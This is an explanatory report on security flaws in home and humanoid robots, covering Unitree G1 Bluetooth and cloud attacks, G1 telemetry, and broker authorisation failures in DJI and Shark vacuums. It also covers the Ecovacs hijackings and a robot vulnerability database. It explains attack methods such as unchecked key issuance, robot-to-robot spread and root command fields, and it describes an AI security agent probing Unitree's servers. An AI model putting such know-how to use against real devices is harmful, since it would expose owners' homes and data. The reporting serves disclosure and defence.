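VulnCheck gives the Bluetooth attack, CVE-2026-76640, a score of 7.7, one point below the chatbot attack. It rates the Bluetooth attack as more complex, probably because of the changing memory addresses. VulnCheck also states in its advisory that the attacker needs no credentials. This was nearly true before July 2026, because the only credential needed then was an account that anyone could open.

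### A faster response

Unitree handled Laflamme's report far better than the one from Makris and Finisterre. Laflamme discovered the cloud flaw in May 2026. According to the timeline Paganini quotes, Unitree fixed it between July 1 and August 6, before Laflamme published anything. The Hacker News dates the fix to July. Because the missing check was on Unitree's server, the company could protect every robot at once without asking owners to install anything.

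On August 6 Unitree paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty: $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chatbot attack. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from December, gives the total as $6,700, which may include a later payment. Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal. Unitree had advertised for security staff around June 2025, during its dispute with Makris and Finisterre, and that may have helped.

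The cloud repair stopped the attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated. An attacker now needs either an account registered to the target robot or a copy of the robot's key from before the repair. The ownership check doesn't invalidate keys already collected, so they presumably still work unless Unitree has replaced them.

There is much stronger evidence that the cloud service was repaired than that the robots' firmware was. On August 28, The Hacker News could not verify any firmware version that fixed the flaws. Хакер wrote on September 2 that Unitree had prepared patches for most of them, but that it was unclear whether owners could get them. Modern Robotics reports that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1 and that this version reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme has not checked the fix himself.

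| | UniPwn (2025) | UniBLEed over Bluetooth (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU | Other models unconfirmed in 2026 |
| Encryption key | The same for every robot | Different for each robot | Improved |
| Check on the sender | One fixed word | Any Unitree account, until July 2026 | Failed again, then repaired |
| Wi-Fi details | Ran as commands | Altered settings and overwrote memory | Failed again, but harder to exploit |
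| Result | Root access | Root access | None |
| Unitree's repair | Not available 17 days after publication | Cloud repaired before publication, firmware reportedly five days after it | Improved |

### Can one robot infect another?

Makris and Finisterre call UniPwn wormable because a hijacked robot could attack others. An attacker with root access can install a program that uses the robot's Bluetooth radio. With the shared key, that program could search for other Unitree robots nearby and repeat the attack on each one. The Wi-Fi name and password are short, but AHA! explains that an attacker can send a longer program in pieces. AHA! also describes how an attacker might walk a hijacked robot towards others to bring them within range.

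The argument is convincing, but Makris and Finisterre do not report a test in which one robot infected another. The tools they released run on a computer or an Android phone and look for robots, then reboot them, open remote login or run a command the user chooses. From these abilities, the researchers infer the risk of a botnet, a group of hijacked robots under one controller. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) marks the flaw as not automatable, which fits poorly with AHA!'s description of it as "extremely viral", possibly because an attacker has to get close to the first robot.

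Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread by setting up one compromised G1 to automatically attack another in the same room. His result is good evidence that infection can pass from one G1 to the next. It does not show that the attack can continue from robot to robot indefinitely, as Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes. Longer chains would have to cope with walls, movement and failed connections, which the test did not include.

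A UniBLEed worm would also have depended on Unitree's server, because every G1 has its own key and the attacker's program would have had to get a new one from the cloud for each victim. The ownership check therefore blocks the worm's spread as well as the first infection, except to robots whose keys the attacker already has. Unitree could not have stopped UniPwn this way, because an infected robot already had the only key the worm needed.

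In an earlier demonstration at the 2025 GEEKCon security event in Shanghai, researchers from the security firm Darknavy took over a humanoid robot with spoken commands. Within a few minutes, that robot used a short-range wireless link to take over a second robot that was not connected to any network, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The researchers then had a hijacked robot walk up to a mannequin and strike it.

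Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) identifies the link as NFC, the technology used in contactless payment cards. This is doubtful, because NFC normally works only over a few centimetres. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only short-range wireless signals. The accounts do not connect the demonstration to UniPwn, but the robots may have been Unitree's, because Xuangan Xiao of Darknavy and two colleagues gave a talk that December on flaws in the company's robots. The talk's abstract, published by the German hackers' association CCC, lists attacks through Bluetooth and through the robots' built-in AI agent.

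All of these infections took place in tests, and nobody has documented an outbreak among robots in use. In late August 2026, vuln.today found that CVE-2026-76639 was not in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. This is weak evidence that the flaw hasn't been exploited, because it had been public for only a few days and an owner might not notice a hijacked robot that kept working normally.

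## What does the Unitree G1 send to outside servers?

The G1 connects to Unitree's servers by itself. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics published the most detailed public measurements of what the robot sends them. He captured regular reports on its battery, joints and software. He did not capture sound or video leaving the robot, though many readers concluded that it streams both to China.

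Two papers describe the work. Mayoral-Vilches's long report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, covers the G1's hardware and software. A shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, combines his findings with the Bluetooth attack UniPwn. The two papers differ in places, and some of their strongest claims go beyond their data.

### Reading the messages before encryption

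The G1 encrypts its reports with TLS 1.3, a version of the standard that protects most web pages. Someone recording the traffic at the router could see where the messages go, when they leave and how large they are, but could not read them. Mayoral-Vilches therefore recorded the messages inside Alias's own robot, after gaining access to its operating system.

Before a program on the robot sends a message, it passes the readable text to a function called SSL_write, which encrypts it. Mayoral-Vilches attached a probe to this function that copied the text before encryption. The copies are good evidence of what the robot sent, because they can be read without guessing at encrypted data. But they include only messages that went through the function while the probe was running.

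The main recording, made on September 9, 2025, lasted ten minutes. It contained messages of 4.5 to 4.6 kilobytes from the program that reports the robot's state. The robot is set to send these reports every 300 seconds. It opens the connection within five seconds of starting up and restores it automatically if it breaks.

### What left the robot and what stayed inside

Each report lists the battery's charge, current, temperature and individual cell voltages. It also gives the tilt and heading of the robot's body, the position and temperature of its joints, the running programs, and processor, memory and storage use.

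Even this information can be sensitive. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review from the CIIRC institute at the Czech Technical University, points out that joint and movement data collected over a long period can reveal how people use a robot and, indirectly, the layout of the rooms. However, a snapshot every five minutes reveals much less than a continuous record.

Mayoral-Vilches also found more than 40 data streams on the robot's internal bus, including sound from two microphones, high-definition video, laser scans, three-dimensional maps and satellite positions. The voice program records continuously, and no light or sound warns people nearby. But the robot needs most of these data to walk and talk, so finding them on the bus does not show that they go to Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note a separate privacy risk, which is that someone on the same local network could listen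 to the unencrypted bus.

The G1 also contains Amazon software for streaming video over WebRTC. The long report treats this as a capability for remote surveillance, but the software may be there to show the camera picture in the owner's phone app, which the G1 already does over WebRTC.

The short paper acknowledges this gap in one place. Before listing the sound, video and mapping channels, it says that "limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". But its abstract describes the robot as "continuously exfiltrating" data from several kinds of sensor. The long report's abstract goes further and includes audio and visual data among what the robot transmits, while its conclusion lists only battery, orientation, motor and software data.

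Press coverage mostly followed the papers' abstracts. ZME Science reported in *Cybersecurity experts say these humanoid robots secretly send data to China* that the G1 sends audio and video every few minutes. IEEE RAS wrote more cautiously that the telemetry "could potentially include" audio and video.

If speech does leave the robot, it most likely goes through a third connection, which links the G1's chatbot to a different server. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* notes that this connection could carry text or voice. That is plausible whenever someone talks to the robot, because a chatbot that runs on a server has to receive the user's words in some form. The researchers published neither the contents of this connection nor the amount of data it carried. They found that the robot does not check the server's certificate, so someone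 able to intercept the traffic could pose as the server.

### 1.3 megabytes or 11 gigabytes a day

The papers give three kinds of figures for how much data the G1 sends, and these differ widely. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 123 bits per second. The long report also counts the bytes sent to each of two servers during the ten minutes, which gives a higher average. Both papers also give rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. The table converts all of these to the same units.

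| Basis of the figure | Average rate | In ten minutes | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds | 123 bits per second | 9.2 kilobytes | 1.3 megabytes |
| Bytes counted, main server | 2.5 kilobits per second | 187 kilobytes | 27 megabytes |
| Bytes counted, second server | 0.36 kilobits per second | 27 kilobytes | 3.9 megabytes |
| Quoted rate, main server | 1.03 megabits per second | 77 megabytes | 11 gigabytes |
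| Quoted rate, second server | 0.39 megabits per second | 29 megabytes | 4.2 gigabytes |

The quoted rates cannot be averages over the ten minutes, because at 1.03 megabits per second the robot would have sent the main server about 400 times as much data as the paper reports.

The most likely explanation is a misread statistic. The long report calls these figures "delivery rates", which is also the name of a value Linux keeps for each connection. That value estimates how fast recent data travelled while the connection was busy, excluding long pauses. A 4.6-kilobyte message that takes 36 milliseconds to deliver has a delivery rate of about 1.03 megabits per second, even if the robot then sends nothing for five minutes.

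The byte count is harder to explain. Two or three of the robot's reports add up to at most 14 kilobytes, but the count for the main server is 187 kilobytes, enough for about 41 reports. The robot may have sent other kinds of messages that were not described. Or the counter may have started when the connection opened, in which case 41 reports would represent almost three and a half hours of normal operation. The long report describes the traffic as "sustained data flows rather than periodic updates", which is hard to reconcile with the 300-second interval it gives.

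The difference matters because video needs far more data than status reports. Even a poor video stream usually takes a few hundred kilobits per second, which fits easily within 1.03 megabits per second but far exceeds an average of 2.5 kilobits. That average is also too low for continuous speech in the audio formats that internet calls normally use. If the byte counts are right, the robot was not streaming video over these two connections during the recording. A written transcript, an occasional photograph or a short sound clip would still have fitted.

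A longer recording could settle most of this. It would need to cover a G1's traffic at the router for at least a day, starting with the robot's first connection to the internet, so that someone could add up the bytes sent to every server, including the chatbot's. A probe inside the robot should copy the readable messages at the same time. The robot should spend part of the day idle in a quiet room, part idle while people talk nearby, and part walking or answering questions. If the idle robot uploaded more when people talked nearby, that would be a strong reason to suspect that it was sending sound.

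### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

Nobody appears to have published such a recording. CIIRC writes that the public evidence on the G1 comes mainly from the two Alias papers and that nobody has independently replicated it at scale across firmware versions. It recommends that buyers who handle sensitive information record the robot's traffic during the first start-up, so some laboratories may have useful data they haven't released.

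The closest thing to a second observation comes from a different robot, a Unitree robot dog, in Benn Jordan's May 2026 investigation. Jordan found what Posch calls highly suspicious traffic to Chinese servers, which appeared when the robot's software determined that nobody was watching it. If true, this would be more troubling than regular status reports because it would imply concealment. But Posch gives no data volumes or message contents, so the account adds little to what is known about the G1.

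The dispute was still open when Unitree exhibited the G1 in Berlin in September 2026. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relies on reporting by Tech Times, found no independent audit of the whole robot that had resolved it. The article repeats the allegation that the G1 sends out audio and video, and adds that it allegedly sends location data too.

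### Are the servers in China?

Both Alias papers treat the servers as Chinese, but neither shows the basis for this. The long report lists the network addresses and states that they are in China, but includes no measurement of where the machines are.

The robot's settings leave room for doubt about whether G1s outside China send data to servers there. They contain one server name for China and another, labelled as global, for everywhere else. A robot in Europe would presumably use the global one. That server could still be in China, but the two names suggest that Unitree separates Chinese customers from foreign ones.

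Unitree stated on September 29, 2025, that its servers are in Singapore or in the customer's own country, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). In its earlier statement on the Go1, which TechBullion printed, the company said only that the servers updating robots overseas were outside mainland China. Gameblog reports in *Le robot humanoïde de Nvidia pourrait envoyer vos données en Chine* (2026) ("Nvidia's humanoid robot could send your data to China") that Unitree repeated the Singapore claim in 2026.

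This conflicts with Unitree's own privacy policy for an older product, its robot dog app Unitree Go, which states that users' information "will be stored in the People's Republic of China" (Unitree, 2023). The policy is two years older than the Alias study and does not mention the G1. Unitree may have moved its storage since then, or it may treat app accounts and robot telemetry differently.

Researchers could test the Singapore claim by measuring how long the server takes to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server that replies within 20 milliseconds cannot be more than about 2,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several cities could rule out most locations. They would locate only the machine that replies, which might pass the data on. Staff in China could also read data stored in Singapore, and Chinese law may compel a company to hand over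 data wherever it keeps them.

### Unitree's reply and the privacy claims

Unitree's September statement confirms part of the Alias finding. The company said its robots stay offline until the customer sets up and authorises a network connection. After that, a robot may send "basic product information" such as its serial number and health status. Unitree denied collecting private or sensitive data without authorisation and promised to improve how it manages permissions.

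Battery readings and joint temperatures fit the description "health status" reasonably well. The joint positions, the body's heading and the list of running programs fit it less well, though a support engineer might want all of them to diagnose a fault. Unitree did not say how often the robots send this data, or whether an owner can refuse telemetry and still allow updates and remote driving. Mayoral-Vilches found no way to do that.

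Owners cannot easily stop the reports from inside the robot. A supervising program restarts the telemetry program if someone stops it, and the settings files are encrypted, so owners can't change the server addresses. Mayoral-Vilches suggests that Unitree designed these obstacles to keep owners from disabling surveillance. He may be right, but many computers restart failed programs automatically, and in the same report he praises the encryption for protecting Unitree's intellectual property and users' data. An owner can still block the servers with a firewall, but the functions that need them will stop working.

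Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the G1's reports breach Articles 6 and 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because the robot neither asks for consent nor notifies anyone. Article 6 requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and Article 13 requires a company to tell people what it collects from them and why.

The Article 6 claim is the weaker of the two because consent is only one of six legal bases, and Unitree could argue that it needs the data to provide its service or to keep the robots safe. It could also dispute that joint temperatures are personal data, although that argument becomes harder to make once a serial number links them to a customer's account.

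Article 13 is a bigger problem for Unitree, because the duty to inform people applies even when a company does not need their consent. The long report slightly overstates the case when it says there was no evidence of privacy policies, since Unitree Go had one. But that policy would not have helped a G1 owner much, because it says a robot dog's operating logs stay in the app and on the local device, and it does not describe regular reports to a server.

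The researchers also claim a breach of California's privacy law because owners cannot opt out. This is doubtful, since the law's opt-out right mainly covers the sale and sharing of personal information, and the study shows neither. All of these claims are the researchers' opinions, not findings of a court or regulator. The short paper's conclusion refers to "potential violations", while Help Net Security presents them as fact.

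### Updates over the same connection

Reading a robot's battery level gives an attacker little control over it. The bigger concern is that the G1's update program also keeps a connection open to the servers that receive this telemetry. In one of the long report's observations, the update and telemetry programs were connected to the same server. Like the Go1's tunnel, these connections start from the robot, so the server can send messages back through the owner's router at any time.

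Someone who controlled the message broker might therefore be able to tell robots that an update was available, as well as read their reports. The robots would still have to accept the software, but NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, a record from February 2026, describes a flaw that allowed an outsider to alter a Unitree firmware update without the robot rejecting it. The affected products include versions of the Go2. Nobody has demonstrated an attack that combines this flaw with control of the broker.

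Mayoral-Vilches examined how an intruder might get into the broker. He installed Alias's Cybersecurity AI, a program that uses a language model to look for security flaws, on the G1's computer and directed it at Unitree's servers. It listed the robot's live connections and searched its files for credentials. It found a private key that any program on the robot could read and the certificates that the robot uses to identify itself.

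The agent then tried to connect to the broker without credentials, and the broker rejected the connection. It also tried the chatbot's server, which dropped the connection. The papers differ on whether the agent tried to log in with the certificates. The long report describes an attempt but gives no result, while according to the short paper, the agent prepared the login and the researchers withheld it for ethical reasons. The agent did not break into any Unitree server, but Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the test "proves" that humanoids can serve as weapons against their makers' systems.

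Alias has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it developed the agent, with support from a European Union innovation programme. The long report calls such software "essential defensive infrastructure", but the experiment did not test the agent as a defence, and the report itself recommends firewall rules and separate networks to stop telemetry.

This interest is a weaker reason to doubt the captured messages, since Unitree admits that its robots send status data. The papers also praise the G1's security as the most mature their authors have seen in a commercial robot, and the long report grades it B+. The same report credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets, even though Mayoral-Vilches had recovered an encryption key shared by every G1. Contradictions like this are a good reason to rely more on the recorded data than on the summaries.

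Because the login was withheld, it is unclear whether the broker restricts each robot to its own messages, which it could do even after accepting the robot's certificate. If it does not, an intruder with credentials from one robot could read reports from all the others, and perhaps send them commands. The agent reported that every G1 uses the same credentials, which would make such a restriction hard to enforce. However, the agent ran on a single robot, and the papers do not explain how it could have established that.

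## Can one person command thousands of home robots over the internet?

Credentials from one robot have worked on others of the same brand for two makes of household vacuum cleaner, but nobody has shown whether the same is true of Unitree robots. In February 2026, a man in Barcelona tried to drive his own DJI vacuum and received data from about 7,000 others. In July, a researcher showed that a certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could run commands on another over the internet, and probably on hundreds of thousands more. Neither of them broke into a server, because the message brokers checked that each connection had a valid credential but not which robots that credential was for.

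### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is connecting, while authorisation establishes what they may do, which for a robot owner mostly means which robots are theirs. Without authorisation, any owner could access every robot, just as hotel guests could enter every room if the locks checked only that a key card was genuine.

An MQTT broker sorts messages by topic, a label that often contains a robot's serial number. A vacuum publishes its battery level to a topic, and the owner's app subscribes to that topic. The app sends instructions by publishing them to a topic that the vacuum subscribes to. A client can also use a wildcard to subscribe to many topics with a single request. The maker's own servers may need wildcards to monitor a fleet, but a customer's vacuum does not.

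The broker therefore has to check the credential when a client connects, and then check that the client is allowed to use each topic it asks to subscribe or publish to. If the broker skips the second check, anyone with one valid token can read the whole fleet's messages. They may also be able to send commands to any robot whose serial number they know, and the messages can supply the serial numbers. Reading and commanding are separate permissions, so a broker may restrict one and leave the other open.

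The missing check is simple to write. Shark's vacuums use the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud, where a company can write one rule with a placeholder for the connecting device's name. The broker fills in each device's name, so the same rule limits every robot to its own topics. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), Amazon also has an audit tool that flags rules without this limit as critical.

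Unitree made the same kind of mistake when its cloud service unlocked any G1's Bluetooth key for any account holder, though an attacker still had to get near each robot.

### The DJI Romo

DJI, the Chinese company best known for its drones, sells a robot vacuum called the Romo that has a camera and a microphone. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to drive his with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, which would otherwise have taken more specialist skill. He then built a remote-control app and gave it the token from his Romo.

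DJI's broker accepted the token and also let the app receive other people's messages. DroneXL (2026) reports that the broker had no access rules for individual topics, so any authenticated client could subscribe to all of them. Lichtenberg (2026) writes that the servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots.

The most detailed account is a report by the technology site The Verge, reprinted as Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. On February 10 Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a Verge journalist. Within nine minutes his laptop had listed 6,700 robots in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. The messages gave each robot's serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the distance it had travelled and the obstacles it had met. Azdoufal could also see the robots' internet addresses, which reveal their rough locations. Including DJI's portable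 power stations, which use the same servers, the total was more than 10,000 devices.

Receiving a robot's status messages is very different from driving it around someone's home. Azdoufal says he could do both, but the evidence for each claim differs.

| Power | Whose robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading status messages | About 6,700 robots, nearly all belonging to strangers | The journalist watched it happen |
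| Copying a floor plan | A Verge reviewer's | The journalist compared it with the plan in the owner's app |
| Watching the camera | Azdoufal's own | The journalist watched him wave to it |
| Watching the camera | That of Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive | Dambricourt's account |
| Listening and steering | Tested "with a friend" | Azdoufal's account |

Azdoufal needed only the 14-digit serial number of the reviewer's robot to get the floor plan. He could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate plan of a home in another country. But he could not drive that robot, see through its camera or listen through its microphone, because DJI had already blocked those functions after he and the journalist contacted the company.

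Azdoufal probably could have steered many strangers' robots before then. If his test with a friend went as he describes, the broker accepted commands for a robot that was not his, and there is no obvious reason it would have rejected commands for the others. But he did not try to steer thousands of robots, and no outsider saw him steer one that was not his.

Some press reports missed this distinction. In *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, Sims includes power stations in the headline's device count and writes that Azdoufal could bypass the camera's PIN on any device by entering a 14-digit code. The Verge reports that Azdoufal used the 14-digit serial number to find the reviewer's robot and, separately, bypassed the PIN on his own robot. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* describes the serial number's role correctly, but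 it too presents him as able to simply open live video from strangers' homes.

### DJI's account of the repair

DJI says it found the flaw in late January during an internal review and began repairs immediately. In March, DJI added in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that two independent researchers had later reported the same flaw through its bounty programme. DroneDJ (2026) points out that this timeline differs from Azdoufal's. He doubts DJI knew about the flaw before he reported it, and no public evidence settles whether it did.

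On February 10, DJI wrongly told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week. About half an hour later, the journalist watched thousands of robots appear on Azdoufal's screen. DJI then explained that its February 8 patch had not reached all its servers and that a second patch on February 10 had completed the repair. By the next morning, Azdoufal's program could not reach any robots, including his own.

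DJI also called the possibility of strangers watching live video "theoretical". It said actual cases were extremely rare and nearly all involved researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". This may be accurate for video, but it does not describe the status messages, which Azdoufal's program had collected from thousands of other people's robots. In its March post, DJI said it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data, and it did not mention the potential exceptions.

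DJI and Azdoufal also argued about encryption, though their statements are compatible. DJI said the robots had always encrypted their connection to the server with TLS. Azdoufal replied that TLS protects messages only on the way to the broker. The broker decrypts them and passes them to any client its access rules allow, which in this case meant any client with a token. DJI also mentioned that the data was stored on American servers, but this did not prevent Azdoufal from reading it in Spain.

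Azdoufal said in February that other flaws remained. One let an owner watch their own robot's video without the PIN, and The Verge considered another too serious to describe before DJI had fixed it. DJI later paid him a $30,000 bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum looks like the lovechild* reports that the second-generation Romo has new privacy measures. The original Romo had three security certifications by March, but DJI does not say when it obtained them, so it is unclear whether the Romo had them while the broker was open.

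### One Shark certificate, many Shark robots

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 bought a Shark robot vacuum, made by the Massachusetts company SharkNinja. He opened it and connected to a debugging console that required no password. Among the robot's ordinary files, he found the certificate and private key it uses to identify itself to the AWS broker.

The rule attached to this certificate did not limit it to one robot. With it, tokay0 could receive messages from all the Shark devices that used the same AWS region, one of the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its cloud, and send messages to any of them. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this to giving each vacuum a private inbox that a stranger's vacuum can also write to. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth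 of the security firm Finite State, who called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

A feature of the robots themselves made the flaw so serious. AWS keeps a cloud document for each device, called a device shadow, that records the device's settings and state. Shark's version can include a field for commands. When new text appears in that field, a program on the robot passes it to the operating system, which runs it with root access. The attacker does not need command injection or a memory error, because the feature is designed to run the text. SharkNinja presumably built it for its own engineers.

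To test the attack, tokay0 bought a second vacuum of a different model. He used the first robot's certificate to get root access to the second over the internet and watched its camera while it drove around. CyberInsider reports that he also controlled its movement. The robots he examined stored maps of the home and the Wi-Fi password in readable form. An intruder could copy the password and, like someone using the Go1's tunnel, try to reach other devices in the house.

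The second vacuum's certificate was properly restricted, so nobody could have used it to attack other robots. The vacuum was still vulnerable, because the attack depended on the permissions of the sender's certificate. One badly restricted certificate is enough to reach every robot in its region that accepts the commands. To reach robots in another region, an attacker would need a certificate issued there with the same faulty rule.

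Sources disagree about why there are two kinds of certificate. The Hacker News reports that the well-restricted vacuum had firmware several years newer, which tokay0 took as a sign that SharkNinja had corrected the rule for new robots but never for old ones. CyberInsider says that vacuum's firmware was older and suggests that the company introduced the mistake later. The Hacker News is probably right, since it attributes its explanation to tokay0. If so, someone at SharkNinja may have known of the problem years before tokay0 reported it, although a routine change could have fixed it by accident.

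### Did 674,000 vacuums fall under one person's control?

To estimate the number of vulnerable robots, tokay0 watched one AWS region for 24 hours. He counted about 10.5 million messages and 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) sent the kind of reply that the command feature produces.

This count covers robots that appear to have the feature, and tokay0 did not run his attack on them. Vacuum Wars states that he observed them communicating with the cloud and did not test them individually. Tom's Hardware and Rogerson write that the robots responded to a "command probe", which would mean that someone had sent them a command. If tokay0 had sent it, he would have run something on hundreds of thousands of strangers' machines, which contradicts every account of his tests, including Tom's Hardware's own. More likely, he saw the robots answering SharkNinja's routine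 commands.

The true number of vulnerable robots could be higher or lower. A robot that was switched off that day, or that received no command, would not have replied even if it had the feature. The count also covers only one Amazon region out of 39, according to Malwarebytes, though SharkNinja may use only a few. But a reply does not prove that the attack would have worked on that robot, and tokay0 demonstrated it between only two models. He thinks the true figure is higher but says it is hard to estimate. Modern Robotics adds that his research does not show which countries' vacuums were in the region he watched.

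Despite these uncertainties, the figure is much stronger evidence of scale than the Go1's total, because the Shark robots were all online within the same day. An attacker with tokay0's certificate could have written a program to send a command to each serial number as it appeared. Some commands would have failed, but most would probably have worked unless SharkNinja or Amazon had noticed the traffic and cut the attacker off.

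### Four months to change a rule

According to The Hacker News, tokay0 contacted SharkNinja on March 1, 2026, and sent the details on March 11. The company confirmed receipt the next day. On April 27 it said the report was under review, and on July 3 it promised to send a completion date by July 10. It didn't send one, so he published his findings on July 13 but withheld the programs he had used.

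SharkNinja fixed the flaw on July 20, a week after publication and 131 days after it received the details. The next day it told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". Modern Robotics reports that tokay0 also lists the flaw as patched on July 20, which gives the company's claim some support.

The repair can be quick. Under Amazon's guidance, the company writes a stricter version of the rule and makes it the default, which applies it to every certificate that uses the rule. SharkNinja may have needed time to check that a stricter rule would not break its app or older robots. That could explain some weeks of delay, but hardly four months, given that it finished within a week once the flaw was public. Replacing the certificates, which tokay0 had also recommended, takes longer.

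By his account, SharkNinja played down the severity and questioned whether "a CVE is appropriate". He requested a CVE number himself on June 11 but had not received one when he published. The flaw, which may have exposed hundreds of thousands of home robots to root access, therefore had no severity score either, while the Go1's tunnel had both a CVE number and a score.

### The Ecovacs hijackings of 2024

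People experimenting on their own robots, or on others' with the owners' permission, uncovered both 2026 cases. Vacuum Wars and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. In several American cities in 2024, however, hackers took over vacuums from Ecovacs, a robot maker based in Suzhou, China. They used the vacuums to chase pets and shouted racist slurs through the speakers.

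Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try email addresses and passwords leaked from other websites until some work. If that is correct, the broker may have applied its rules properly, because the server could not distinguish the intruder from the owner. The failure was in authentication and exposed only the robots of people who had reused a password.

The camera was also protected by a four-digit PIN, so a password alone should not have been enough to use it. But in December 2023 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an attacker could bypass it by writing an app that skipped the check. Ecovacs's explanation therefore covers how the hackers got into the accounts, but not why the PIN was so easy to bypass.

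Ecovacs robots had other flaws. A US government advisory, reproduced by GCVE, warns that an attacker within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could in some cases take complete control of a robot. GCVE's records of individual flaws date from January 2025. One describes vacuums and lawnmowers that did not properly check whether they were connected to a genuine server, so an attacker who intercepted the traffic could alter it and possibly change a software update (GCVE, 2025). Parts of the phone app had the same weakness, which could let an attacker steal login tokens (GCVE, 2025). An attacker could also work out the robots' root password from the model and serial number (GCVE, 2025).

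The hijackers could in principle have used stolen tokens instead of passwords. However, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted only a proof of concept for each of these three flaws, not real attacks, so Ecovacs's explanation remains more likely.

### How the three cases compare

| | DJI Romo | Shark | Ecovacs hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Internet, with the token from one robot | Internet, after removing a certificate from one robot by hand | Internet, with the owner's password, according to the company |
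| Depth | Status data and floor plans, with camera, microphone and movement in small tests | Root access, camera and movement in a test on one robot | Movement and speaker, in real attacks |
| Scale | Data from about 6,700 robots | 673,816 robots in one region seemed to accept commands | One account at a time, with no reliable total |
| Repair | About two weeks after DJI says it found the flaw | 131 days after SharkNinja received the details | New passwords for the accounts, updates for the robots' other flaws |

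The Shark flaw was the most dangerous of the three because it combined root access with a very large fleet. The Ecovacs hijackings were technically the simplest and are the only ones known to have harmed anyone. The hijacked robots shouted abuse in their owners' homes, which requires neither root access nor a mistake in the broker.

DJI and SharkNinja, like Unitree with its cloud service, could fix their flaws for every robot at once. Even a vacuum that had been switched off for months was protected when it next connected. But the repair must reach every server, as DJI's incomplete first patch showed. The advisory for the Ecovacs flaws tells owners to update both the robot and the app, and some never will.

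Owners have to wait for the company to make a repair on the server. Until July 20, Shark owners could protect their vacuums only by taking them off Wi-Fi and giving up the app, the cleaning schedule and the maps. As with the Go1, the repair would not remove a program that an intruder had already installed, and a copied Wi-Fi password would keep working until the owner changed it. In its published statement, SharkNinja did not say whether it had looked for installed programs or copied passwords.

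## How common are such flaws in other robots, and are they fixed?

Researchers have found that a military robot dog and some factory arms and lawnmowers had flaws like those in Unitree's robots. Public records confirm fixes for only about half of the known flaws in robots, according to an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched the database on December 2, 2026.

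Modern Robotics summarises the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16. Of 255 robot-specific records, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%). It judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this is its own analysis and that the attacks are unproven.

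### What the counts can show

The number of flaws in the database is a poor guide to the number of vulnerable robots, because a smaller problem can easily have more public records. The UniPwn attack on Unitree's robots has four CVE numbers, while the Shark flaw, which may have exposed more than 600,000 vacuums, had none when its finder published it.

The counts also depend on what people call a flaw. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), which presents an earlier database, defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that someone can use directly to gain access to a system. Makers sometimes deny that there was a mistake. Unitree, for example, called remote control like the Go1's a common feature.

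The biggest distortion in the public record probably comes from which robots researchers can get hold of. Huang and colleagues chose the Go2 for their audit partly because it is affordable and open enough to examine, whereas many industrial robots are expensive, closed or hard to obtain. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, writes that he and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, bought a Go2 with their own money and spent seven days attacking it. Few people could do that with a military robot. Two Spanish researchers, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio, helped find five of the six flaws that Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE announced in one military robot in 2025 and 2026. Without their work, the public record would list far fewer flaws in that robot.

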